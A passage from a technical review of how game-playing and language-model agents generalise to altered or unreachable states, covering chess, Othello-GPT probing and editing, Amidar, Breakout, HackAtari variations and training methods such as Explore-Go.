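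A starting position usually has several good moves. In the 959 Chess960 starts, the network advanced its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 72% of the time, and Stockfish did so 28% of the time. If both had chosen their openings with these frequencies regardless of how the pieces were arranged, they would have agreed in about 12% of positions. They agreed in 22.7%, so the network's choices seem to have depended partly on the pieces behind the pawns. Its 88.8% for the top ten is much weaker evidence of this. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, and good players seldom advance a pawn by one square there, which leaves about 12 plausible moves. A random choice among those 12 would be one of the best ten 83% of the time.

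On the boards with knights and rooks, the network agreed with Stockfish about as often as random moves would. A board with nine knights and three rooks has very roughly 70 legal moves, and picking one at random would score 1.4%, 4.3%, 7.1% and 14.3% in the last four columns. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network could not adapt its strategy to these boards. They may be right, but White is far enough ahead that many moves probably win, so a poor match with Stockfish doesn't show that the network's moves were bad.

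The same doubt applies to the fall from 56.3% on the ordinary test set to about 30% on the boards with surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops. A player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves. The ordinary test set is also easier in one respect, because Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the boards in their original version also appeared in training. The top-5 score for surplus pieces can even be lower than the top-3 score, because the two scores cover different boards. The top-5 count excludes boards with fewer than five legal moves, and the top-10 count includes only 543 of the 1,000 boards.

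It would be more informative to measure how much each move costs. Stockfish evaluates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues convert these into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Giving away a pawn lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41% in an even position, but only from 97.5% to 96.5% with a ten-pawn lead. A measure like this would show whether the network, when it had three queens, threw away wins or just won by another route.

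### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. In the Chess960 tournament, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so poor opening moves don't explain the low score. The network's patterns seem to have been less useful in the positions that followed, while its opponents could search from those positions as usual.

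The gap almost disappeared in games against the public on Lichess, where the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and play worse without them. These ratings are weak evidence because each comes from 100 games in a separate pool of players, and people were the opponents in 14% of the ordinary games but 57% of the Chess960 games.

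In Horde, the network made legal moves 96% of the time but came last with a score of 15%. Its opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which is built for chess variants, because Stockfish can't pursue Black's goal. According to the paper's text, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and played better with the new goal than with the old one. But the paper's table of results implies that 76 was its total, with 45 wins as Black, and only this fits the score of 15%. Black also had an advantage, winning about 61% of the games between the engines, so the network's slightly better record as Black doesn't show that it adapted to the new goal.

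### Language models and randomly placed pieces

The chess transformer had trained only on boards, more than 500 million of them. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave a similar test to general-purpose language models, which did much worse. The researchers placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, and kept only boards that the rules cover. For comparison, they used well-known openings and positions reached after ten random moves by each side.

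At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the positions after random moves and 51.6% of the random placements, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's last figure is partly due to a length limit that cut off 40% of its responses to random placements. Of its complete responses, 54.3% contained illegal moves. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random placements. With moderate reasoning effort, its average loss on these boards fell by 65% to 299 centipawns. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, so at most 30% of its moves were illegal.

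Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence of poor generalisation, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules can be harder to follow in some positions than in others. A player in check has few legal moves, and checks and pins are probably more common in random positions than in those from opening theory. On one random board in the paper, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning missed that White was in check.

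The models may also have misread the board. Pleiss and colleagues tested only one way of describing it, a standard notation that replaces consecutive empty squares with a number, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wrote out every square for their networks. It's therefore unclear how many of the illegal moves come from misreading the board and how many from misapplying the rules.

### An Othello board edited inside a network

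Some networks never receive a description of the state, so an evaluator can't directly show them an unreachable one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied one such network, Othello-GPT, trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT received only a list of the squares played so far and learned to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't just have memorised sequences.

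A list of legal moves always leads to a reachable board. To test unreachable boards, Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They first trained probes, small classifiers that read the contents of each square from these activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. To change the colour of a disc, they then adjusted the activations x step by step,

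x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α is the step size and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. They repeated this in every layer from a chosen one onward, because later layers otherwise draw on unedited information.

After each edit, they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted each move wrongly included or omitted as an error. Editing the network reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per board on 1,000 reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 unreachable boards. The network could evidently predict legal moves on boards that no game produces.

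This shows less than an ordinary intervention on the latent state would. The experiment changed the network's internal record of the board, but not the game or the list of moves. It therefore tests how the network gets from a board to its legal moves, but not how it gets from a list of moves to a board. Li and colleagues describe the unreachable boards as far from the training data by definition, but each edit changed only one disc.

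*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later refined the account of the internal board, reporting that the activations represent discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With this description, simple vector addition is enough to edit the board, whereas Li and colleagues had looked for black and white discs and needed more complex probes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that even an edit in a single layer had some effect. But a probe can read the board even when the network doesn't use it, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports is the case for shallow versions of the network.

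The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that the Othello work supports the view that large language models build world models, and he connected this with a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the claim if "understanding" means that the network uses a representation of the board when it predicts Othello moves. Understanding in this sense does not imply that the network could acquire a comparable representation of something else.

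The Othello result also depends on the rules of the game. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler variants, and used three methods to change the colour of one disc. They scored each edit from −1, if the network's predictions still matched the old board, to +1, if they matched the new one. In standard Othello, the methods scored between +0.81 and +0.83 and worked on both reachable and unreachable boards. In a variant where players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, only one method worked, scoring +0.78 on reachable boards and +0.61 on unreachable ones.

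In another variant, discs never change colour, and every game fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, though in a different order. A disc's square therefore determines its colour, and every edit failed, with scores of −0.93 or lower. Unreachability alone can't explain the failures, because in a third variant, also without colour changes, no game could produce the edited boards either, yet one method scored +0.86 when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game.

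The checkerboard variant meets Witty and colleagues' criterion, since the rules determine which moves are legal after a disc changes colour. But as Brodjian and colleagues point out, the training games never show this. A network could fit those games perfectly without representing colour separately from position, so its failure on the edited boards doesn't mean it learned the game badly.

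## Partially completed boards in Amidar and Breakout

Editing a game is more direct than editing a network's activations, but it requires access to the game's latent state. That state is hard to access in the original Atari games, so researchers have rewritten some of them. For their study of Amidar, Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, a copy of the game in which they could fill segments, move the player or remove enemies at any moment.

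A player finishes an Amidar board by traversing every segment of track. Standing still earns nothing, and it isn't safe because the enemies keep moving along the track on a fixed schedule. An agent can survive by watching the enemies or by learning when each part of the track is safe.

### One filled segment

In their main example, Witty and colleagues started a trained agent from its usual position on a board with one segment already filled. With 87 segments left instead of 88, the agent was at least as close to finishing, and only about 1% of the reward for segments was unavailable. Its total reward nevertheless fell by an order of magnitude.

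No player could produce such a board. A segment fills when the player walks its whole length, so the filled segments always form a connected trail from the starting position. A lone filled segment elsewhere on the board could not be part of such a trail. Even a segment next to the start would be filled too early, because the enemies would have moved by the time the player had walked it.

### Five changes to the starting board

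The tested agent was a deep Q-network with three refinements that were state of the art at the time. A dueling architecture estimates the value of the state and the relative merit of each action separately, then combines them. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, which counteracts overestimation of action values. Prioritised replay trains the network more often on the experiences it predicted worst.

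Witty and colleagues made five kinds of change, always before play began:

| Change | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Segment added | Adds one vertical segment of track at a random place |
| Segments filled | Fills one to four segments that don't touch each other |
| Enemy removed | Removes one to four enemies |
| Enemy shifted | Moves one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path |
| Player moved | Puts the player on a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy |

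The evaluation also used off-policy states from human starts, agent swaps, and 10 or 20 random actions. These states differ from the agent's usual ones in several ways at once. When a person hands over the game, for example, the player, the enemies and the filled segments may all be in an unfamiliar arrangement, so one can't tell from a failure which of them caused it. By contrast, each of the five edits changes only one component of the latent state.

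### An agent that stands still

The agent did worst when it started with segments already filled or with the player moved. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it traversed a single segment. Agents trained directly on these two kinds of start earned 77% and 90% of the baseline's usual reward, so the boards themselves were not especially hard.

In normal play, the trail of filled segments always connects the player's position to its starting position. The two worst changes break this connection, because one fills a segment the player has not visited and the other moves the player to a place the trail does not reach. After the other three changes, the player is still in its usual place on an unfilled board, so the first moves of a learned route may still work. This could explain the pattern, but it is only a conjecture.

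The agent also consistently overestimated the value of both off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors in unaltered play were small and spread about evenly around zero. Double Q-learning did not prevent the overestimation, perhaps because it corrects estimates only for the experience the agent trains on. In the sample runs that Witty and colleagues show, episodes starting from unreachable states were shorter than those starting from off-policy states, and the overestimates were larger.

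Across the experiments, the agent overestimated value most where it collected the least reward. Witty and colleagues conclude that its ability to choose actions well is related to its ability to estimate value. But part of this relation follows from how the error is calculated. If a network predicts 40 on every board, and the agent gets 40 on a normal board and 4 on an altered one, its value estimate error rises from 0 to 36 only because the reward fell. Their chart also divides each error by the reward collected, which makes the errors look even larger on boards where the agent did badly. The overestimates do show that the network did not predict how badly the agent would do.

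The 2021 journal version by Witty and colleagues has the same main conclusion as the 2018 paper, that the networks make poor decisions in states that differ only slightly from on-policy ones. Its abstract adds that the analysis focuses on deep Q-networks, which it describes as the networks "that kicked off the modern era of deep RL".

### Distance inside the network

A filled segment changes only a small part of the screen. Witty and colleagues measured how large the change was for the network by recording the activations of its last layer and calculating how far the test states were from the training states. The agent earned less reward as this distance grew, and boards with filled segments or a moved player were among the farthest.

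Witty and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise the altered boards, and point out that a network could also fail by treating states that differ in important ways as the same. A large distance isn't necessarily a fault, though. A good player would also notice that a segment was already filled, and a network that represents this fact will have different activations. These are harmful only if the network hasn't learned how to respond to them. Five kinds of change are also too few to establish a general relation between distance and reward.

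Witty and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned reusable features of the game. They froze the convolutional layers, which process the image, and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps on a version where the enemies respond to the track around them. The agents that had explored more in training had performed better on altered boards. If better image features were the reason, these agents should also have performed better after retraining, but they had no consistent advantage.

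### Enemies that leave their timetable

Changing how the enemies in Amidar move can reveal whether an agent tracks them. Toybox, a collection of rewritten Atari games introduced in *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), lets a researcher pause a game, export its state, edit it and resume play. A later paper of the same name (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) used it to give the enemies three new ways of moving: following a rule based on the board's layout, turning at random, and chasing the player when it was in their line of sight.

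The agent had trained with enemies on a timetable. With the enemies in their usual starting positions, far from the player, it made progress under all four rules. Tosch and colleagues then started the enemies close to the player. Surprisingly, the agent still did well, but only because this version of the game has a jump button that lets the player get past enemies. Without jumps, the player died quickly under all three new rules. It didn't die quickly under the timetable, but that isn't evidence of skill, because the timetable returns moved enemies to their scheduled positions at the next step.

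Tosch and colleagues conclude that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. Witty and colleagues would class this test as transfer learning, but it is still a fair test of whether an agent avoids enemies, because the enemies are visible and touching them is fatal under every rule.

### Three requirements for Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick disappears when the ball hits it, and the player loses a life if the ball gets past the paddle. The game has two identical levels worth 432 points each, so a perfect score is 864.

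Foley and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. After 10 million training steps, the first agent averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86. The second trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777, with a standard deviation of 154, or about 90% of the maximum. Someone watching the second agent might well conclude that it understood the game. Foley and colleagues turned this impression into three requirements:

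- The agent quickly clears any single brick left on the board.
- It can return the ball whatever the angle of launch.
- It quickly finishes any nearly complete tunnel through the wall.

Each condition had 30 trials. In each trial, the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, and it failed if it lost the ball or ran out of time.

#### The last brick

Results for the first requirement were mixed. The median time to clear the last brick ranged from about 20 steps to about 400, depending on where the brick was. The agent with more training cleared many more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest bricks took as long as those of the agent with less training. Foley and colleagues had expected symmetry between the left and right sides of the wall, but they found no obvious pattern. They suspect the agents were not good at aiming at a lone brick, and suggest the agents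 may have learned only to keep the ball in play.

An agent that only keeps the ball in play will usually clear the last brick eventually, so the time it takes is informative. Speed also affects the agent's return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice for Atari agents, a reward of 1 contributes 0.82 to the return if it comes after 20 steps, but only 0.02 after 400.

#### The launch angle

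The agents largely met the second requirement. Tosch and colleagues later described the test as covering 72 launch angles, one every 5°, of which only a few occur at launch in ordinary training. The agent trained for 50 million steps completed the level at least once from every angle where this was possible. But its results varied widely, and one success in 30 trials is easy to achieve: an agent that completes the level in only one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of doing so.

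This agent had more trouble when the ball was launched almost vertically. It sometimes kept the ball bouncing straight up and down in the middle of the board, returning it each time with the exact centre of the paddle but clearing no more bricks.

No agent could score in Breakout when the ball started horizontally. The game has no gravity, so the ball bounces between the side walls forever without reaching the bricks above or the paddle below, and the paddle can't move up to meet it. Every action therefore has an optimal value of 0, and an evaluator should leave out the two horizontal angles.

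The Breakout agents' success at other launch angles contrasts with the failure in Amidar. Foley and colleagues note that the ball bounces through many different angles during a game, so an unusual launch may soon lead to a familiar situation. Toybox's Amidar is deterministic, but its Breakout contains some randomness, so a Breakout agent can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them doesn't establish which of these differences mattered most.

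#### The nearly complete tunnel

When a player opens a column in the wall, the ball can slip through and bounce between the ceiling and the upper bricks, clearing many of them quickly. DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari agents presented this as a strategy its agent learned. To test whether their own agents sought out tunnels, Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a single column and left the rest of the wall intact. They repeated this with each brick in the wall as the one left in its column.

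They rejected the third requirement. The agents hit the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged. The agent trained for 10 million steps preferred the right side, and the one trained for 50 million preferred the central column. Both could therefore dig a tunnel in ordinary play, but neither would change its aim when another tunnel was almost finished. Tosch and colleagues repeated the test and found that their agent quickly cleared one central column, took somewhat longer in the column to its left and parts of the upper left, and was about equally slow everywhere else.

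Most of these test boards seem to be unreachable. A player digging from below can't hit a brick until the ones beneath it are gone, so the last brick left in the column could only be the top one. The wall has six rows, so only about one test board in six could arise in play. But this doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the agent's speed in finishing a tunnel depended mainly on the column, not on which brick was left.

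### Simplified Atari games

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, but newer agents fail similar tests. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a way to alter the original games by overwriting parts of their memory during play, without needing the source code. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used an expanded version with more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested four kinds of deep agent that learn action values or their distributions (DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN) and two that learn a policy more directly (PPO and IMPALA). The newest, i-DQN, dates from 2025. The agents trained on 200 million frames of the ordinary games, with sticky actions.

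Most of the variations were meant to make the game easier for people, or at least no harder. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty alone may explain it, but it can't when the game has become easier.

The table gives scores for Amidar and Breakout. The agents' scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Judging by their names, one Amidar variation shows the player as a paint roller and the other shows the enemies as pigs.

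| | Amidar | Paint-roller player | Pig enemies | Breakout | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | – | – | – | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| MDQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| People | 115 | 360 | – | 8 | – | 10 |
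| Random actions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PPO's Breakout score did not fall when all the bricks were turned red, but it dropped from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were turned red. In Amidar, i-DQN coped fairly well with a new player but not with new enemies, while the reverse was true of PPO. Testing an agent on a single altered version of a game can therefore give a misleading impression of its robustness.

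If these changes affect only what the agent sees, they test perception, not how the agents would play on a half-finished board. A closer parallel to the filled segment is a variation of Space Invaders whose shields start three pixels further to the right. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475 and MDQN's from 6,183 to 820, but PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158 and IMPALA's from 11,514 to 8,252. As in Amidar, a small change to the starting state badly hurt agents that learn action values. PPO and IMPALA did much better here, but not in general. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of 15 games.

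Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's success may have to do with how it collects and reuses experience. It's hard to separate this from the effect of its network, partly because their paper is inconsistent about which networks the agents used. The main text says that only IMPALA used a different network from the other agents, but an appendix says that PPO used an IMPALA-style one.

### How people coped with the same changes

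Blüml and colleagues also recruited people who were not professional players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played the ordinary version for another 15, and then spent 15 minutes on an altered version. The analysis covers 128 people and 15 games. On average, people did better on the altered version in 13 of the games, while the agents usually did much worse.

The comparison uses the relative change in performance after subtracting the score of random play:

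change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

Here M and R are the player's score and the random score in the ordinary game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered one. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, PPO's performance changed by −99%, IMPALA's by −75% and people's by +32%. These percentages compare each player with its own performance in the ordinary game, so they don't show who plays the altered game better. People gained only about two points, from 8 to 10, while IMPALA still scored 76 after its loss.

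Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of the ordinary game, and beginners can improve a lot in that time. Letting half the participants start with the altered version would have separated the two effects. The figures for single games are also uncertain, because each game had few players. In Amidar, the average rose from 115 to 360, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 46 to 220 and from 52 to 930. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants did worse in a new maze, perhaps because they were tired or had learned routes through the old one.

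None of this explains why PPO's score fell from 391 points to 4. People who are still learning a game can improve enough to hide a small loss, but the agents had finished training and their losses were very large. People also had the advantage of already knowing that a ball is still a ball when its colour changes, while the agents had learned everything from one version of one game.

### Easier for people, but with less to earn

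Making a game safer can also remove the rewards an agent has learned to collect. In Kangaroo, the player's main task is to reach her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while human players' scores rose from 460 to 2,431. PPO had scored highly in the original game without learning to reach the joey in the safer one. Blüml and colleagues see this as a conflict between the agents' goals and people's, since the agents put fighting enemies before rescuing the joey, but the reward function had given the agents points for fighting.

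Freeway is easier to interpret, because the player scores only by getting a chicken across a road. With all the cars stopped, people's scores doubled from 18 to 36. IMPALA's rose slightly from 33 to 35, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN, which had learned to cross between moving cars, scored 0. In StarGunner, however, four of the six agents scored more when the flying enemies stood still, and DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000. Simplifying a game evidently helps agents in some cases, but not reliably.

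### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Replacing the image with information about objects solves part of the problem. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on binary masks, which show where the objects are but not their colours. These agents scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with a red paddle and ball, so the usual PPO agent collapsed because it failed to interpret the image. But in Freeway, the agents with masks still fell from 33 points to 0 when the cars stopped, even though the masks showed where the cars were.

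SCoBots, which turns the screen into object properties and chooses actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses HackAtari to test agents trained on the ordinary versions of 13 games, including Amidar and Breakout. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may tune their agents to HackAtari's particular variations as the test becomes popular. *JAXtari* (2026) rewrites the games in editable code, as Toybox did, which makes new variations easier to create. It also runs the games on the fast processors used for training.

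Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can attempt an Atari game without training on it. They may be less dependent on a habitual route, but they don't yet play the ordinary games as well. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that PPO agents still ranked first in 14 of 16 games in a comparison that paused the game while the models chose their moves. The survey also describes a test in which researchers consistently renamed every term in the card game Slay the Spire and found that part of the language models' performance had depended on prior knowledge of the game.

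## Training on a wider range of states

An agent that learns from its own play trains mostly on the states its current policy leads to, so narrow experience may explain many of the failures on altered boards and after takeovers. Developers can widen that experience by starting training episodes in more varied states. This should help in the added states, but the benefit is less certain in states that training still can't reach.

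### Random starts in Amidar

Witty and colleagues tried three changes to the training of their Amidar agent, each based on a standard remedy for overfitting in supervised learning. They varied the length of training, added random actions at the start of each episode, and made the network smaller.

The random actions helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 of them collected almost twice as much reward as the baseline agent from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board, and it beat the baseline in every other condition. Because the random actions were legal moves from the usual start, the agent could not reach a board with a lone filled segment in training, yet it still did better than the baseline on such boards. Broader experience therefore seems to help even in states it doesn't include. But if an agent's reward has fallen to a tenth of its usual level,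 doubling it brings it up to only a fifth of that level.

When one enemy started further along its path, this agent's reward came close to that of an agent trained entirely on such starts. This may be because random starts change the timing of the game. Random moves tend to leave the player near where it began, while the enemies move along their paths for 50 steps. The agent then meets the same part of the board with the enemies in different places, so it can't rely on a route that is safe only at a particular time.

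Varied starting states don't guarantee good learning, however. The agent that Witty and colleagues trained on boards with enemies removed earned only 14% of the baseline's usual reward, although fewer enemies should make the game safer.

One experiment on training length compared versions of the baseline agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions with the final one, at about 50 million. Longer training raised the reward in the ordinary game but slightly reduced it elsewhere. This doesn't show that more data is harmful in itself, because the agent's policy changes as it trains, and its later data may come from a narrower set of states. Policy confounding, in which an agent's settled habits make a misleading cue look reliable, could also cause the drop.

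Some smaller networks also did better on altered boards. Halving the fully connected layers, which turn image features into action values, helped most. Removing the last convolutional layer helped mainly when the enemies had changed. Witty and colleagues call the effects of all three training changes minor and sometimes counterintuitive, though one change nearly doubled the reward.

### Restarting from old states

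Lan and colleagues first tried to reduce relay failures by letting the agent practise takeovers. They trained up to 16 other SAC agents, collected states from their better runs, and started about 90% of the tested agent's training runs from those states. They did not add the other agents' recorded experience to the training data, because most reinforcement-learning algorithms handle unfamiliar actions in such data badly.

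This worked, but it required training all the other agents first. Self-trajectory augmentation avoids that cost by restarting the agent from states in its own history. Since an agent's policy changes during training, its old states can differ considerably from its current ones. The algorithm chooses them as follows:

1. It scores each state by the sum of the next 50 rewards and stores the state if its score is among the best in the latest round of training.
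2. When it needs a starting state, it randomly picks a few candidates from the store, leaving out those whose scores have become too low by the agent's current standards.
3. It starts a short run from the candidate with the lowest predicted return.

The score covers only 50 steps because the agent sometimes tries a bad action late in an otherwise good run, and the states before that mistake are still useful. The runs can be short because relay failures usually happen soon after the takeover.

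The third step selects states in which the agent used to do well but is no longer confident. In Humanoid, the SAC agents' predictions averaged 590 in their own states. In strangers' states, they averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed, so low predictions helped identify states where the agent was likely to fail. In Hopper, the corresponding averages were 363, 355 and 337, which are much harder to tell apart.

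The table shows failure rates in per cent when agents took over from SAC strangers that had no part in their training.

| Training | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 38.0 | 26.9 | 32.6 |
| With states from 1 other agent | 55.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| With states from 4 other agents | 24.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| With states from 16 other agents | 13.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Self-trajectory augmentation | 5.8 | 7.3 | 9.8 |

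Self-trajectory augmentation cut the failure rate by a factor of at least three in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered three robots and four kinds of stranger. It did not lower the return in ordinary tests, and it used no more than the usual three million training steps. The method with 16 other agents needed about 17 times as many steps in total.

Restarting from old states is not enough by itself. When the algorithm picked them at random, the Humanoid failure rate was 19.7%. Choosing the less promising of two candidates reduced it to 8.5%, and choosing the least promising of five reduced it to 5.8%. The Hopper failure rate also depends heavily on the settings. With five candidates, it was 14.1% in the experiment that varied the number of candidates, compared with 9.8% in the table, which used tuned settings.

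Training on states from just one other agent seems to have worsened the results in Humanoid. Lan and colleagues suggest that the tested agent overfitted to the other agent's runs, though the results varied a lot between agents. Adding states therefore doesn't necessarily broaden what an agent learns, especially if the new states are all alike.

These experiments can't show what happens in unreachable states, because a stranger's states are only off-policy. The agent could have reached them in training, and some of its earlier policies may have come close to doing so.

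### Explore-Go

*Explore-Go* addresses unreachable states directly. The paper is named after its training method, which works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. For k steps, the agent ignores the task's rewards and only explores.
3. The agent then attempts the task from wherever it has ended up, as if the episode had started there.
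4. The algorithm trains the agent only on what happens after the exploration.

The fourth step lets the method work with PPO, which needs data from the agent's current policy. The agent acts normally after exploring, so PPO effectively trains on ordinary episodes with more varied starts. The exploration data can train a separate exploring agent.

#### A cross with coloured backgrounds

The paper uses a small cross-shaped maze to explain why this might help in unreachable states. The agent starts at the end of an arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has a different starting arm and background colour. The agent can move between the ends of neighbouring arms, but it can't change the background. The test uses a white background, which doesn't appear in training, so every test state is unreachable.

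The grid measures five cells by five, so each arm has two cells outside the centre. On the shortest path in each task, the agent visits only the two cells of its starting arm, and the right action is the same in both. The four tasks together therefore contain 8 states on optimal paths, and in all of them the colour alone determines the right action:

Pr(right action | colour) = 1

With all four arms included, there are 8 cells for each of 4 colours, or 32 states. Each colour now occurs equally often with each of the four actions:

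Pr(right action | colour) = 1/4

An agent that trains on all 32 states can succeed by using position alone, but not by using colour alone. The extra states work like data augmentation, in which researchers train a network on altered copies of its examples, such as recoloured pictures that teach it that colour doesn't matter. Here exploration produces the variations, so nobody has to decide beforehand which features are irrelevant.

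This makes success on white backgrounds more likely, but doesn't guarantee it. A lookup table could store the right action for all 32 states and still have no entry for a white background. The argument relies on the network learning a rule based on position and applying it to the new colour.

The experiment supported the argument. Ordinary PPO learned all four training tasks but did not consistently solve the white tasks. PPO with up to eight random steps before each attempt learned more slowly but reached similar training performance, and it did significantly better on the white tasks. These results are averages over 100 training runs.

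#### Mixed results on Procgen

The method helped much less on the 16 games of Procgen. Random actions were unlikely to take the agent far in these games, so the researchers trained another agent to explore. This second agent earned rewards for finding observations new to it and explored for up to 200 steps per episode. The main agent trained on 200 levels of each game, and the researchers tested it on 100 others.

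Explore-Go did not differ significantly from ordinary PPO in 11 games. It may have been slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja and better in Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot. In the last three, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes a lot even when the player hardly moves. The researchers therefore suspect that their exploring agent did not explore very well. Explore-Go also left the main agent with less data, because exploration steps counted toward the total. With only five training runs per game, small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

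### More exploration, worse value estimates

In a 2026 journal version, Weltevrede and colleagues identify another reason why wider experience may help less than expected. They trained a DQN agent in the four-room grid and added a small fraction of random moves to its replay buffer. Performance on unseen doorway layouts improved slightly and training performance hardly changed, but the agent's value estimates became less accurate, even in the training layouts.

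Researchers measured the gap between the estimated and the optimal value, averaged over every state the agent could reach in training. Value estimate error (VEE) uses the value the agent obtained instead of the optimal value.

The inaccuracy comes from the way DQN learns. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the network adjusts its estimate for that move towards the target

r + γ × (highest estimated action value in s′)

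If the estimates for s′ are wrong, the target is wrong too. Suppose γ is 0.9, s′ is three steps from a goal worth 1, and all other rewards are 0. The optimal value of s′ is then 0.9² = 0.81, and the correct target for a move into s′ is 0.73. But if the agent has rarely trained on moves from s′, it might estimate the value of s′ at 0.3, which gives a target of 0.27. Random moves often lead to states the agent has rarely trained on, and once there it may not make the moves that would correct the estimate.

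Extra data can both help and hurt. In the cross-shaped maze, adding states, even with wrong targets, would weaken the link between colour and action. But the network may have to learn a new accidental pattern to fit those targets, such as a rule for one colour in one position.

Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent attempts the task from each new starting state and learns what follows. In the four rooms, it improved the performance of both DQN and PPO on 200 unseen layouts and made DQN's value estimates more accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested DQN agents that kept exploring heavily throughout training. These agents tried a larger share of the possible state-action pairs than agents trained with Explore-Go, but their value estimates were less accurate and they did worse on the new layouts.

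The comparison suggests that accurate targets matter as well as varied states. But Explore-Go changes both, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the trade-off. A more direct test would add the same random moves with correct targets, which a researcher could calculate in such a small grid.

The method also worked in a first-person maze from the game Doom, where the agent can't see the whole state. The agents trained with the goal in one of four places, and the test used 14 places. Explore-Go did significantly better in the test, although training performance was similar. Most of the successful experiments, including simulated robot tasks, involve reaching a target position or arrangement. This may partly explain why they went better than the Procgen experiments.

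### Caution where experience gives no guidance

An agent can visit a state any number of times without learning what it should do there. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. It sees its rewards only in the left half of the room, though the rewards in the right half count just as much. A neural network, the reward model, learns from the left half to predict rewards everywhere.

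When both halves contained the same kind of plant, the robot watered equally well in both. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, and watering a cactus reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the two looked different to it.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and compare it to poor extrapolation to unreachable states. But the robot encounters the cacti throughout training and only the penalty is hidden, so more exploration would not help.

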